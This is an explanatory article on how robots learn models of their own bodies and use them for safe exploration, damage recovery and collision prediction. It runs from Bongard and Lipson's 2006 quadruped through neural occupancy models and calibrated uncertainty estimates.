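# How robots use learned models of themselves to explore safely and avoid damage

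## What is a robot's self-model, and why would it prevent harm?

A self-model is a model, usually learned from data, that predicts the shape of a robot's body, where that body will be, or how it will respond to commands. Any robot that plans its movements needs some form of self-model. *Body models in humans, animals, and robots* (2020) notes that an industrial arm ships with its model built into the controller, and that model stays fixed. In much recent research, the robot learns the model from its own sensors, because its body changes as joints wear, sensors drift, parts break and technicians replace them. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) surveys robots that keep learning after delivery, and treats maintaining the body model as a task with no direct counterpart in software-only agents.

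A self-model is useful because it can take the place of experiments. *On the Origins of Self-Modeling* (Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes self-modelling as a way to plan and compare behaviours internally, without costly physical trials. If a behaviour would make the robot break a window with its elbow, the robot can calculate this without moving.

### Shape, geometry and force

Self-models hold three kinds of content, and a model can be good at one of them and useless at another.

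A robot's shape, or morphology, matters for preventing harm because any part of the robot can hit something. Many earlier learned models predicted a quantity chosen in advance, such as the position of the hand. Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) argued in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* that such a model may not help in a crowded workspace, where the whole arm has to avoid obstacles. They proposed an occupancy model, a self-model that predicts whether the robot's body fills a given point in space at given joint angles.

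A self-model can draw a robot's body accurately and still be wrong about its kinematics, the geometry of where each part of the body ends up when the joints turn by given angles. Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, tested this on a simulated seven-joint arm, using two models that differed only in their joint axes. The models' pictures were almost equally good, 0.55 decibels apart on a standard measure of image quality, and changing the background from white to black reversed their ranking. Yet one model misplaced the hand by 34 mm on average and the other by 2.5 mm. Planning software found joint angles that put the hand within about 0.03 mm of the target according to both models, but when the arm carried out the commands, it missed by 7.6 mm with one model and 2.3 mm with the other. A robot therefore can't confirm that its self-model is accurate by checking it against the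 model's own pictures and equations, and needs an outside measurement of where the hand went.

Dynamics is how the robot responds to forces and commands, such as how quickly a loaded arm speeds up, whether a foot slips, and whether the robot stays upright. A self-model that covers only the body's geometry can predict collisions but not falls. The 29-joint humanoid in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) had a camera view of itself and a person, along with proprioception, the internal sensing of its own joint angles, speeds and forces. By matching the two streams, it learned to pick out its own body in 99.7% of frames, and then to predict which points in space that body fills. This was enough for it to reach for a lamp. But the model contains no physics, so the robot needed external support to stay standing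 when it copied whole-body poses from a person.

Hu, Chen and Lipson (2022) modeled a robot's dynamics directly in *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation*. Their model takes five frames from a camera on a 12-motor legged robot, plus a proposed command, and predicts how far the robot will move and turn. It learns the effects of mass, friction and motor delays only from its training data, which came from motor babbling, the random or exploratory movement a robot makes to gather data about its own body.

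### Separating the robot from its world

A world model is a learned model that predicts what happens next in the robot and its surroundings together, given an action. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it in much this way and mildly criticizes the literature for also applying the term to video predictors and to predictive structure inside large control networks. In practice, world models and self-models overlap. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, rebuilt and tested the Robotic World Model, a learned simulator for a four-legged robot. It mainly predicts the robot's own proprioceptive readings, so it is closer to a self-model than its name suggests. Conversely, a legged robot's self-model inevitably learns something about the floor.

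Still, the two can come apart, and Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Know Thyself*, wrote down how. Let r be the state of the robot, w the camera's view of everything else, a the action, and let a prime mark the next moment. Then

P(r′, w′ | r, w, a) = P_robot(r′ | r, a) × P_world(w′ | w, r, r′, a)

The robot part predicts where the arm goes, and the world part predicts what that movement does to the objects on the table. The team trained the world part on a five-joint arm, then attached it to the robot part of a quite different seven-joint arm. The new arm could manipulate objects without new training data. The equation assumes that the arm's next state depends on its command and not on what it touches. That is reasonable when the arm pushes small objects but false when it leans on a wall.

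Self-modelling usually does the opposite, keeping the robot part and replacing the rest. Hu and colleagues, in their work on the legged robot, give the example of a tennis player who takes up badminton and has new rules to learn but already knows how to run and grip a racquet. This makes new tasks safer, because the robot does not have to bump into things to rediscover how far its arm reaches. A self-model seems to help more when the body is more complex. Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared robots that learned a task directly with robots that learned a self-model first, and found that the advantage of the self-model correlated closely with the number of joints (R² = 0.90).

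Some evidence suggests that reusable body knowledge appears even when nobody builds it in. Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026), in *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, trained one controller to make a simulated quadruped walk, wiggle and bob, cycling through the three behaviours. They grouped the neurons that were active together and found that the largest group changed less between behaviours than the others did. When the robot moved on to a new behaviour, freezing that group gave better performance than freezing an equal number of other neurons, and damaging it did more harm. Calling the group a "self" goes a little beyond this evidence, because the three behaviours share gravity and the simulated floor as well as a body, and the group may reflect any of these.

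### Learning what is dangerous

Most robots that learn to walk or handle objects by practice use reinforcement learning. The robot tries an action chosen by its policy, the program that selects actions, and receives a number called a reward. The policy is then adjusted to make actions that lead to more reward over time more likely. Nobody tells the robot which action is right. In model-free reinforcement learning, the policy learns from these trials alone. A model-based robot also learns a model of what its actions do, so the policy can practise inside the model before it controls the motors.

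A robot that learns by trial and error will make mistakes. A fall can break the robot, damage property or injure a bystander (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026, *SafeExplorer*). Falls in simulation do no damage, and learned walking controllers often come from hundreds of thousands of simulated attempts. But the simulated body never exactly matches the real one, which will also change.

Safe exploration is learning by trial while keeping harm within a set limit during the learning itself, not only at the end. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, put the requirement sharply: poor performance is tolerable while the robot learns, but the safety limit has to hold in every single episode. (The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, which puts a ceiling on expected harm alongside the reward.)

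To avoid dangerous actions, a robot must predict them, and it seems to need examples of them to do so. A self-model reduces this need because the robot can learn a lot about its body from harmless movements. For example, an arm can learn its own reach by moving in empty space, and its reach plus the position of a wall is enough to predict a collision that has never happened. The argument is weaker for dynamics, because a legged robot learns very little from gentle steps about the point at which it tips over.

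A self-model can prevent harm in three ways. First, it can predict a bad outcome before the robot acts, in time for a safety filter to stop the movement. A safety filter sits between the controller and the motors and either lets an action through or replaces it with a safer one. Second, the model can help detect damage, because a gap between predicted and actual movement suggests that the body has changed. This idea goes back at least to a four-legged robot from 2006. Third, if the model comes with a sound estimate of its own error, the robot can detect where its predictions are unreliable and switch to a fallback policy, a cautious controller for when the planned action may be unsafe.

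### Knowing how wrong the model might be

Some prediction error comes from randomness in the world, such as sensor noise, and is called aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks as the robot collects more. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, contrast a noisy joint sensor, which corrupts the readings while the body behaves as before, with a heavier object or a change in friction, which makes the learned model wrong. The robot needs better readings in the first case and gentler commands in the second. In simulated manipulation with both disturbances at once, a controller that matched the remedy to the cause succeeded 80.4% of the time, against 59.4% for one that applied both remedies at every alarm. The experiment somewhat overstates the benefit, because the better readings came from sampling the sensor repeatedly at one frozen instant,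 which is possible only in simulation.

The standard way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is ensemble disagreement. Engineers train several models on the same data and measure how much their predictions differ. The models make similar predictions where training data were plentiful, but their predictions tend to diverge when an input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data, because the data didn't constrain them there.

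The spread must also be the right size for the model to be calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often its predictions turn out right. A range that is meant to contain the truth 68% of the time should do so. Singh tested the five-member ensemble that accompanies the Robotic World Model on forecasts of a hundred steps, or two seconds. The spread put the errors in very nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but the truth fell within one spread of the prediction only 4.6% of the time. This is partly because the five members share much of one network and the software feeds each of them the group's average prediction at every step, so their forecasts have little chance to diverge. When each member ran on its own predictions instead, the figure rose to 33%. Singh tested only one robot with one gait and trained no controller on the model, so the practical effect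 of the miscalibration is unknown.

A correct ranking is enough to choose the less risky of two movements, but the size of the estimated error also matters for a safety proof or a rule that stops the arm whenever the predicted clearance is smaller than the likely error. Wendl and colleagues prove that their method stays within its safety limit with high probability, provided that the robot's true behaviour f satisfies |f − μ| ≤ βσ in every situation, where μ is the model's prediction, σ its estimated uncertainty and β a multiplier. If σ is far too small and β is not raised to compensate, the proof no longer applies to the real robot.

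The same concern applies to vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025), the first study of whether these models' confidence matches their success rate, found miscalibration in them too.

### An arm, a wall and a tool

Suppose an arm's self-model gives its length as 0.50 m, and a wall stands 0.52 m from the shoulder. The model correctly predicts that a full swing will clear the wall by 2 cm. Then the arm picks up a tool that extends 0.06 m beyond the hand, but the model stays the same. It still predicts 2 cm of clearance, but the true reach is now 0.56 m, so the path of the swing overlaps the wall by 4 cm.

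A safety margin that requires 5 cm of predicted clearance would prevent the collision, but it would also block the swing when the hand is empty and the arm would pass safely. A robot that blocks too many safe movements is not much use. The margin is also unreliable, because the tool is longer than 5 cm. If the wall is at 0.555 m, the predicted clearance is 5.5 cm, so the controller permits the swing and the tool runs half a centimetre into the wall.

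Correcting the model works better, because a controller that uses a length of 0.56 m while the hand holds the tool and 0.50 m otherwise forbids the original swing only when it is dangerous. People seem to make this kind of correction without thinking. *Multi-Modal Learning of Keypoint Predictive Models for Visual Object Manipulation* (2020) cites an experiment in which people who had used a 40 cm tool then moved as though their arms were longer, and applies the idea to a robot by adding the grasped object to its kinematic chain. The correction also depends on how the robot grips the object. In *GeMuCo* (2024), a robot learned to control the tip of a duster held at three lengths and three angles, and the longer the duster, the more the tip moved with the angle. If the 6 cm tool is tilted 60 degrees away from the line of the arm, the true reach drops to about 0.53 m, and the swing still hits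 the wall, though by only about 1 cm.

Ensemble disagreement would not have caught the mistake. If the models take only joint angles as input, the angles in this swing appeared many times in training, so every model predicts that the fingertips will be at 0.50 m and the spread is close to zero. The situation is out-of-distribution, but the inputs do not show it. A self-model that includes dynamics is more likely to catch the mistake, because the added weight makes the arm accelerate slightly more slowly than predicted, and that gap can show in a small, slow movement well away from the wall.

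## How can a robot learn how its own body moves?

A robot can learn how its body moves by sending commands to its motors, recording the results, and searching for a model that would have predicted them. The less physics its engineers supply beforehand, the more movements the robot needs to learn from, and each extra movement is another chance to break something. Since 2006, researchers have mostly moved towards supplying less.

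### The four-legged robot of 2006

Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson, at Cornell University, ran the best-known early experiment, using a small four-legged robot. It had eight motorized joints, an angle sensor on each joint, and two tilt sensors on its main body. The joint sensors only confirmed that the motors had reached the commanded angles, so the robot had to infer how its parts fitted together from how its body tilted as its legs moved.

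The team did not give the robot its own body plan, but they did give it a physics simulator and a set of parts. Each candidate self-model was a simulated robot with eight limbs, joined in any flat arrangement from a single chain to a branching tree. The software had to find the arrangement that matched the hardware, and it worked in a cycle:

1. The robot makes a random movement, by turning its motors to a set of angles, and records how its body tilts.
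2. The software searches for 15 candidate self-models that would have produced the same tilt. Many different bodies can explain one recording, so the candidates usually differ.
3. The software tries out possible movements on all 15 simulated bodies and picks the one on which their predictions disagree most.
4. The robot performs that movement, and the software revises the candidates to fit all the recordings so far. It then looks for the next movement.
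5. After 16 movements, the software takes the most accurate candidate and uses it to work out a way of walking, entirely in simulation. The robot then performs the result.

The robot learns from each movement because it looks for movements on which its candidate models disagree. Suppose two candidates are left, a star whose legs all join the main body and a chain whose limbs attach to one another. If both predict a tilt of 10 degrees when motor 1 turns, the robot learns nothing about which is right by turning it. If the star predicts that turning motor 4 will tip the robot 20 degrees to the left and the chain predicts 5 degrees to the right, turning motor 4 and reading the tilt sensor rules one of them out. With 15 candidates, where ŝᵢ(a) is the tilt that candidate i predicts after movement a, the software looks for the a that spreads ŝ₁(a), …, ŝ₁₅(a) as far apart as possible.

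Two years earlier, Bongard and Lipson, in *Automated Robot Function Recovery after Unanticipated Failure or Environmental Change*, had tried a simpler cycle on a robot that existed only in simulation. Each trial was the best attempt at walking so far, and the software used the resulting sensor readings to correct its self-model. They found that comparing how far the robot and its self-model walked was a poor way to score the model, because two nearly identical bodies running the same program soon drift apart. In one example, sensor readings from robots with the same motor weakened by 10% and 20% stayed close for about 250 time steps and then diverged. A self-model that is almost right about the body can therefore still be a poor guide to where the robot will be a minute later, so the software compared only the first 20 steps.

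To test whether choosing the movements helped, the 2006 team compared their method with two versions in which the robot moved at random. In the batch version, the software fitted its models to all the recordings at the end, while in the step-by-step version it refitted them after every movement. All three methods used 16 movements and roughly 250,000 simulated trials, and the team ran each one 30 times on the intact robot and 30 times after damaging it.

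| | Random, batch | Random, step by step | Chosen by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that found the right structure | 7 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Mean model error, intact robot | 9.62 cm | 9.70 cm | 7.31 cm |
| Mean error in the length of the damaged leg | 5.60 cm | 4.55 cm | 2.17 cm |

Refitting the model after every movement made little difference by itself, but choosing which movement to make did. With only 30 runs per method, the difference between 8 and 13 successes could be due to chance, but the differences in mean error are much too large for that. Even the best method got the robot's structure wrong in 17 of its 30 runs.

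The team then used one of the better models to search for a gait 30 times, from different random starting points, and the robot performed all 30 gaits. It didn't travel exactly as far as the model predicted, probably because it's hard to simulate friction and the way some symmetrical postures can tip in either direction. But it moved forward fairly consistently, while 30 random movement patterns moved it in no particular direction. So a model built from 16 tilts of the body was good enough to produce a kind of walking that the robot had never practised.

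Next, the team removed the lower part of one leg. The software kept the limb arrangement it had already found and adjusted only the limbs' sizes, over 16 more movements. The damaged leg was 9.7 cm long, and the disagreement method misjudged that length by about 2 cm on average, less than half the error of either random method. With the corrected model, the software found a different gait that made up for the short leg, and the robot kept moving forward.

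### Disagreement as a stand-in for error

A robot cannot directly measure how wrong its self-model is, because that would require a correct description of its body to compare the model with. But it can always compute how much its 15 candidate models differ. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson tested whether this disagreement indicates how wrong the models are. Across the 30 runs that used the disagreement method, those whose candidates agreed more also tended to have more accurate models, with a rank correlation of 0.425 (P < 0.02).

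This correlation is modest. Its square is about 0.18, so agreement accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in how the runs rank by error. Agreement is still useful because the robot can compute it, whereas only the experimenters can see the error. More than half of the runs had ended with the wrong structure, so a robot that picked a run at random would probably have planned its gait for a body it didn't have. The team picked the run with the most agreement, which had converged on the right structure, and used its best model for all the walking tests.

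Singh's much later ensemble ranked its errors far better, at 0.90, but the two figures measure different things. Singh compared individual forecasts from one trained ensemble, while the 2006 team compared whole runs, each with its own set of candidates.

Candidate models can disagree only about things they can represent, so they can all agree and still be wrong. After the damage, the 2006 software could change only the limb lengths in its models. If a motor had jammed instead, the software would presumably have accounted for the odd readings by fitting wrong lengths in all 15 candidates, which might have come to agree on them. The arm holding the tool had the same problem because none of its models could represent the tool.

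To learn, the software looks for the movement on which the candidate models disagree most, but to walk, it needs a model on which they agree. The movement that would teach the robot the most is also the one whose outcome it can least predict, so a robot that has to stay safe must decide at each moment whether it is learning or walking.

### Replacing the simulator with a neural network

The 2006 method depends on a hand-written simulator with the right physics. Quanta Magazine (2019) describes this built-in knowledge as a few "hints about physics", which somewhat understates it, since the method starts with a full simulator and a list of eight limbs. Kwiatkowski and colleagues, including Lipson, later criticized the method's reliance on this knowledge.

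The team had good reasons for using a simulator, though. People can see at once whether a simulated body is right, which they can't do with the weights of a neural network. The simulator could also predict things the robot hadn't measured. The robot recorded only its tilt, but the search for a gait depended on how far each one would carry it. The physics engine could calculate that distance from the inferred body, which a network trained only to predict tilt could not do.

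In 2019, Robert Kwiatkowski and Lipson, by then at Columbia University, stopped using a simulator. Their off-the-shelf, four-joint arm moved at random through about 1,000 trajectories of 100 points each. A neural network learned to predict from the motor commands where the arm would go, by reducing the gap between its predictions and the recorded paths. The early versions were far off. After less than 35 hours of training, the self-model matched the arm to within about 4 cm, according to the university's announcement, *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines* (Evarts, 2019).

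Four centimetres is a large error for an arm that has to pick up small balls. When the arm did the whole task using only the self-model, without feedback, it succeeded 44% of the time. When it could recalibrate its position between steps, it succeeded every time. Feedback can compensate for a lot of error in a self-model during grasping, but it is less useful for avoiding collisions, because the robot may get no correction until it has hit something. The wall in the earlier example stood 2 cm beyond the arm's reach, so a model with a 4 cm error can't reliably predict whether the arm would clear it.

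The self-model was reusable. Discover's *Scientists Gave This Robot Arm a 'Self Image' and Watched it Learn* reports that the arm wrote "hi" with a marker with no further training. Then Kwiatkowski and Lipson swapped one part of the arm for a longer, misshapen one to imitate damage. Evarts reports that the robot detected the change, collected new data, retrained its model and went back to picking up balls with little loss of performance. But it gathered the new data by moving at random again, with an arm that was now longer than its model predicted.

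The network needed far less built-in knowledge than the simulator but far more movement, about 1,000 trajectories compared with 16 actions, although the robots and movements were too different for a close comparison. The laboratory also lost the ability to inspect the model by eye until it built its later occupancy models, which produce a picture of the robot's body. Columbia Engineering points out that such a picture can be useful to people nearby because they can see, for instance, that the robot's model shows its arm as shorter than it is.

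### A legged robot that compares 100 commands

Legged robots are harder to model than an arm on a table, which can't fall over and whose hand ends up in much the same place however fast it moves. Hu and colleagues trained a camera-based model to predict how a command will move their 12-joint robot. The model learns from the robot's actual movement after each random command, so nobody has to label the data. The network gets no description of the robot's shape, its joints or the task.

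To walk somewhere, the robot generates 100 candidate commands, runs each of them through the model, and executes the one whose predicted movement fits the goal best. Then it takes new pictures and starts again. If the goal is to turn left, for example, it picks the command with the largest predicted turn to the left, and if the goal changes to walking forward, the same model can rank the same 100 commands again. Nothing has to be relearned, because the model predicts the movement and leaves it to a separate rule to say which movement is desirable. (The same predictions also help the robot detect damage.)

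This is close to the last step of the 2006 cycle, with two differences. The 2006 robot planned a complete gait and carried it out without feedback, so a small error could grow from one step to the next. Hu's robot plans one command at a time and observes the result before planning the next, which gives errors less time to build up. It also relies on a single model and picks the command with the best predicted result. If the model greatly overestimates how well one of the 100 commands will work, the robot will probably choose it. Comparing predictions from several models could reveal that only one of them rated the command so highly, but would take more computing.

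### Predicting how every visible point will move

Some robots have no joint angles to measure. A soft rubber hand, for example, bends along its whole length, and engineers struggle to model it with equations or fit it with sensors. In *Controlling Diverse Robots by Inferring Jacobian Fields with Deep Networks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) solved much of this problem by using a camera. *Nature* published the work on June 25, 2025 (MIT EECS, *Robot, know thyself*).

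A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities: it gives the amount by which each output changes when each input changes a little. A Neural Jacobian Field is a network that provides such a table for every point in space around the robot. Its central equation is

δx = J(x, I) δu

Here x is a point on the robot, I is the current camera image, δu is a small change in the commands to the motors or air valves, and δx is how far and in which direction the point will move as a result. If the table for a fingertip has an entry of 3 mm per unit of pressure in valve 2, half a unit more pressure should move the fingertip by 1.5 mm. For a point on the thumb, the entry for valve 2 might be close to zero, so the network has to learn which command moves which part of the body.

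Li and colleagues collected training data by filming each robot with 12 cameras for two to three hours while it executed random commands. Standard software measured how each part of the picture moved between frames. During training, the network receives an image from one camera and the change in command, and predicts how the robot moves in three dimensions. From this, it computes what another camera should have recorded, and it learns mainly by reducing the difference from the real recording. It also learns the robot's shape by predicting the colours and distances that the other camera measured.

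After training, the system needs only one camera. A person specifies how certain points on the robot should move, a search program uses the Jacobians to find the change in commands that should produce this movement, and the robot executes it. The program updates the commands about 12 times a second.

The team tested four robots. The most expensive was the Allegro hand, a commercial hand with 16 joints that costs more than $15,000. The system opened and closed its fingers with errors of less than 3 degrees per joint and less than 4 mm at each fingertip, as measured by the hand's own precise joint sensors, which the controller didn't use. On a $270 educational arm with a lot of play in its gears, the average error was under 6 mm for movements that weren't in the training data. The raw predictions were least accurate for this arm, missing the observed motion by 6.8 pixels on average, compared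 with 1.2 for a soft, air-driven hand that cost $300 to print.

In one test, the team glued a rod to the top of a soft platform that bends like a wrist and hung 350 g of weights from the rod, which made the platform visibly sag. Without retraining, the system still brought the platform to within 7.3 mm of its target. The added load makes the Jacobians somewhat inaccurate, but the controller still pushes in roughly the right direction and uses the camera to track the remaining distance. As with the 2019 arm, much of the accuracy comes from this feedback.

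The method is less suitable for foresight. Its predictions hold only for small changes from the pose in the current image, so to check a long swing in advance the robot would need images of poses it has not reached yet. The Cornell simulator and the occupancy models don't have this problem, because they accept any joint angles. The training also leaves out momentum. The cameras took each picture after the robot had settled, so the network learned where a finger comes to rest but not whether it overshoots on the way, which can knock over a glass. Li and colleagues point to contact as a weakness and suggest adding touch sensors. The effect of pushing with a leg depends entirely on whether it is touching the ground, and an outside camera may not show this.

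### Body knowledge inside an ordinary controller

All these methods build the self-model deliberately, but a robot might also develop one as a by-product of learning several behaviours. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues found a stable group of neurons in a controller trained this way. They call the group a "self" because they define a self as whatever stays the same when the task changes.

The stability of this group is well supported. Over 916 behaviour switches in 10 training runs, the rest of the simulated quadruped's network changed by an average of about 17 percentage points more than this group did. Controllers that had practised only one behaviour for as long showed a much weaker split between a stable group and the rest of the network. The team found the same pattern in a six-legged robot and in a simulated arm performing various manipulation tasks, although they had to set the threshold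 for grouping neurons differently for each body.

The evidence that the group matters for performance is weaker. Freezing it, rather than other neurons, improved performance by a median of 1.6%, and damaging it reduced performance by a median of 0.6%. When the team resampled their data, these effects went in the expected direction in slightly over 90% of the resamples, which is suggestive but not strong evidence. The team also built a physical quadruped, but it only replayed joint movements recorded in simulation, so it tested whether the movements were possible and not whether the "self" works in a real body.

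Jhunjhunwala and colleagues don't claim that the robot is conscious, and they deliberately use a minimal definition of a self. For safety, the main shortcoming is that the stable group of neurons returns nothing a planner or safety filter could check, whereas a self-model in the sense used so far takes a command and returns a prediction. Nobody has shown that leg length can be read from these neurons. A better test would be to change the length of the legs but keep gravity and the floor the same. If the group encodes the body, it should change more than the rest of the network.

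### Is motor babbling itself unsafe?

A self-model lets a robot predict harm before it acts, but a robot that learns the model by moving has to act first, when it can predict the least. A random command can swing an arm into the table, press two fingers against each other or tip a legged robot over. Babbling after damage is even worse. Bongard and Lipson warned that repeated trials can aggravate the damage and drain a limited battery, and that they make the fault harder to diagnose by continually changing the robot's state.

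A robot can first babble, or try random movements, in simulation. Hu and colleagues built a simulated copy of their legged robot, but they needed its design files and the masses of its parts to do so. The network may start with no knowledge of the body, but the engineers built their own knowledge of it into the simulator. Simulation therefore makes babbling safe only to the extent that people already have a good model of the robot. They usually have one when the robot leaves the factory, but it is less accurate after a year of wear and no longer matches the robot just after a leg has snapped.

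Restricting the robot's movements can also make learning safer. Hu's robot used a gait generator, a program that produces leg movements within a limited range, so it never tried arbitrary commands. In Li and colleagues' method, a person chose a safe range for each motor or valve by hand before the random commands began, although they describe the method as learning without expert intervention. Such limits are sensible and probably prevent most accidents, but limiting each motor separately still allows harmful combinations. For example, two fingers can collide while each stays within its range. Training only on gentle gaits also gives the network little data about violent ones. The self-model is therefore least reliable when the robot most needs it, such as after a slip that leaves it in a posture the gait generator never produces.

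The remaining way to limit damage is to make fewer movements and learn more from each one. In Bongard and Lipson's simulated experiments, four trials were usually enough to restore a damaged robot. They contrast this with a physical robot in someone else's experiment, which learned by trial and error and needed 400 trials and nearly seven hours to regain 72% of its ability. One of their own simulated runs, which they also use for comparison, took 3,550 trials to regain 80%. Suppose each random movement has a 1% chance of breaking something. A robot that makes 16 of them has about a 15% chance of at least one breakage, and a robot that makes 1,000 is almost certain to have one.

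But choosing movements by disagreement can make each one riskier. A movement is very informative if some candidates predict a fall and others don't, so the search will tend to select it. If this raises the chance of breakage to 5% per movement, 16 movements carry a 56% risk. That is still much lower than the risk from 1,000 random movements, but it's no longer small. The 2006 search maximized disagreement alone, which was reasonable for a small robot on a tabletop. A more cautious version would first rule out every movement that any of the 15 candidates predicts to be harmful, then pick the most informative of the rest. Even this would offer little protection at the beginning, when all 15 candidates may be badly wrong.

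The robots in these experiments were mostly small, cheap or soft, which also made the experiments safer, but that doesn't help with a humanoid as heavy as a person. For a heavy robot, it seems best to combine the approaches. The robot could start from a simulator, move slowly within limits set by a person, and widen those limits only as its predictions prove accurate near the edge of what it has already tried. The first limits would still depend on people's own model of the robot's body, which the robot couldn't check until it moved.

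## Can a robot foresee that a movement will hit something?

A robot can predict a collision if it has the obstacle's position, from a camera or a map, and an occupancy model, which predicts the space its own body will fill as it moves. Researchers have used such models to move arms around obstacles and through a hole in a board. The predictions are useful but not yet reliable. In one test with simulated paths, about 3 in 100 of those the model had classified as safe failed.

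### From a body model to a collision test

An occupancy model takes a point in space, x, and a set of joint angles, θ. Some versions return the probability that the robot's body occupies the point. Others return a signed distance, d = f(x, θ), from the point to the robot's surface, which is positive outside the body, zero on the surface and negative inside. Changing θ moves the whole predicted body while the real robot stays still.

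To test a pose against a mug, the software covers the mug with sample points and computes the distance from the robot to each of them. *Physics-Informed Eikonal Caging for Whole-Arm Manipulation Planning* (2026) uses the smallest of these distances:

clearance(θ) = min f(x, θ), over all sample points x on the object

If the three nearest points are 4 cm, 1.5 cm and 7 cm from the arm, the clearance is 1.5 cm, and the pose passes if the required margin is 1 cm. If the model returns collision probabilities instead, the software accepts the pose if the highest one is below a threshold.

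A movement passes through many poses, so the software repeats the test along the path. If it checks a half-metre arm every 2 degrees of shoulder rotation, the hand travels about 1.7 cm between checks, and the software could miss a collision halfway between them unless the margin is at least 0.9 cm. The sample points also have to be close enough together that a finger can't pass between them.

A path planner uses this test to search for a safe route. One common planner, the rapidly exploring random tree (RRT), starts from the arm's current joint angles. It repeatedly picks a random set of angles and takes a small step towards them from the nearest pose it has already accepted. The planner discards the new pose if the model predicts a collision there, and otherwise adds it to the tree. The search ends when a branch reaches the goal, and the robot moves only after that. A variant called RRT*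 also keeps shortening the route.

This test can miss collisions between two parts of the robot, because an occupancy model predicts whether the body fills a point, not whether the forearm and the upper arm both fill it. The planner needs another check for these collisions. *CSSDF-Net* (2026) notes that earlier work often assumed the manufacturer's joint limits would prevent them. It trains one network to predict the distance to both self-collisions and collisions with obstacles.

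### Why it helps if the model is differentiable

A plain collision detector returns only yes or no. A yes doesn't show which joint to turn or how far, so the planner has to try another pose. A differentiable model also provides a gradient, the rate at which the clearance changes as each joint turns. *Implicit Articulated Robot Morphology Modeling with Configuration Space Neural Signed Distance Functions* (2023) uses this gradient to guide an arm towards or away from a point.

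Suppose the clearance is 1 cm and the robot needs 3 cm. If each degree of elbow rotation adds 0.4 cm of clearance and turning the wrist has no effect, turning the elbow by about 5 degrees should be enough. The gradient changes as the arm moves, so the software takes small steps and recalculates after each one. The same method can bring the hand to a target by finding joint angles that reduce the distance between them.

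Some models measure the distance in joint angles instead of centimetres. *Neural Configuration-Space Barriers for Manipulation Planning and Control* (2025) describes this as the smallest joint movement, in radians, that would bring the robot into contact with a point. If the distance is 0.2 radians, the robot can move to any pose less than 0.2 radians away (in a straight line through joint space) without touching the point. One calculation therefore covers a whole region of poses, which a yes-or-no detector would have to test one by one.

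*Funnel planning and control for manipulators using neural Signed Configuration Distance Functions* (Wullt, Verginis and colleagues, 2026) used such regions to plan paths for a simulated six-joint arm. The planner found paths in half the time needed by an earlier planner that relied on repeated collision checks, and the paths were 20% shorter with five times the clearance. A controller then keeps the arm inside the safe regions even when something pushes it off the planned path.

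The team proved that the controller stays within these regions, but the regions are collision-free only if the distances are right. When the team checked 10,000 regions, 6% contained at least one pose that would collide. In 99.9% of the regions, any excess was less than 0.061 radians, so the team subtracted that amount as a safety margin. This is about 3.5 degrees, which at the shoulder of a half-metre arm moves the hand by 3 cm. With this margin, about one region in a thousand would still be too large.

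### The arm with five depth cameras

Wullt's team trained their network on the known shape of the arm, whereas Chen and colleagues, who proposed the occupancy model in their 2022 *Science Robotics* study, had their robot learn its shape by observation. As an arm moved at random, five depth cameras around it recorded the distance to whatever was in front of them. The team collected 7,888 poses from the real arm and trained a network to predict the signed distance from any point to the arm's surface. According to Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Imagine Itself* (2022), the robot observed itself for about three hours, and the model was accurate to about 1% of the workspace, which would be 1 cm in a workspace one metre across.

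The team used the model to check for collisions in the path planner RRT*, and used the model's gradient to find joint angles that would reach a target. They ran 100 planning tasks in simulation. The model classified 95 of the paths as collision-free, and 92 of those succeeded.

Of the 95 paths that the model had classified as safe, 3 (3.2%) failed. With so few failures, the true rate for similar movements is quite uncertain, and the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 9.0%.

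A 3.2% failure rate is impressive for a robot that started without a description of its body, but it's too high for unsupervised work near people. Over 50 such movements, it gives an 80% chance of at least one failure, and even the most favourable end of the interval gives a 28% chance. Ordinary movements far from any obstacle should be safer than these planning tasks, though a real arm also has problems that a simulation leaves out. The team would need about 3,000 approved paths in a row without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

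Average accuracy is a poor substitute for this kind of test, because the average includes many points far from any contact. *A Physics-Informed Collision Learning Framework for Collaborative Robot Motion Generation* (2026) therefore also reports the false-negative rate, which is how often a model predicts that a colliding pose is safe. When the researchers trained an earlier model, PairwiseNet, on uniformly sampled data, it classified every colliding pose in their test set as safe, probably because uniform sampling produces few examples near contact. Their method adds a training penalty for false negatives, since a false alarm usually only makes the robot take a detour.

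### Learning from flat images

Five calibrated depth cameras are hard to set up outside a laboratory. In *High-Degrees-of-Freedom Dynamic Neural Fields for Robot Self-Modeling and Motion Planning*, Schulze and Lipson (2023) removed the need for depth measurements. They trained an occupancy model of a simulated seven-joint arm on 5,588 ordinary images, each labelled with the joint angles and the camera position. To separate the effects of the joints, they began with images in which only one joint had moved, then added images in which two or more had moved.

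The model's surface was off by 2.4 cm on average, or 1.94% of the workspace's height. In one of five example poses, the error was 5.3 cm. When Schulze and Lipson used the gradient to reach for an object, the search sometimes got stuck if the arm started far away. RRT reliably found a route in those cases, but needed many more calculations.

The model predicts low density, meaning weak evidence of a solid body, where it is uncertain. The uncertainty is greatest towards the end of the arm, because the position of the last link depends on all the joints before it. If the threshold for counting a point as part of the body is too high, the outer parts of the arm disappear from the model. A collision test would then treat the hand as empty space, although the hand is often the part nearest to the obstacle. Lowering the threshold is safer but produces more false alarms.

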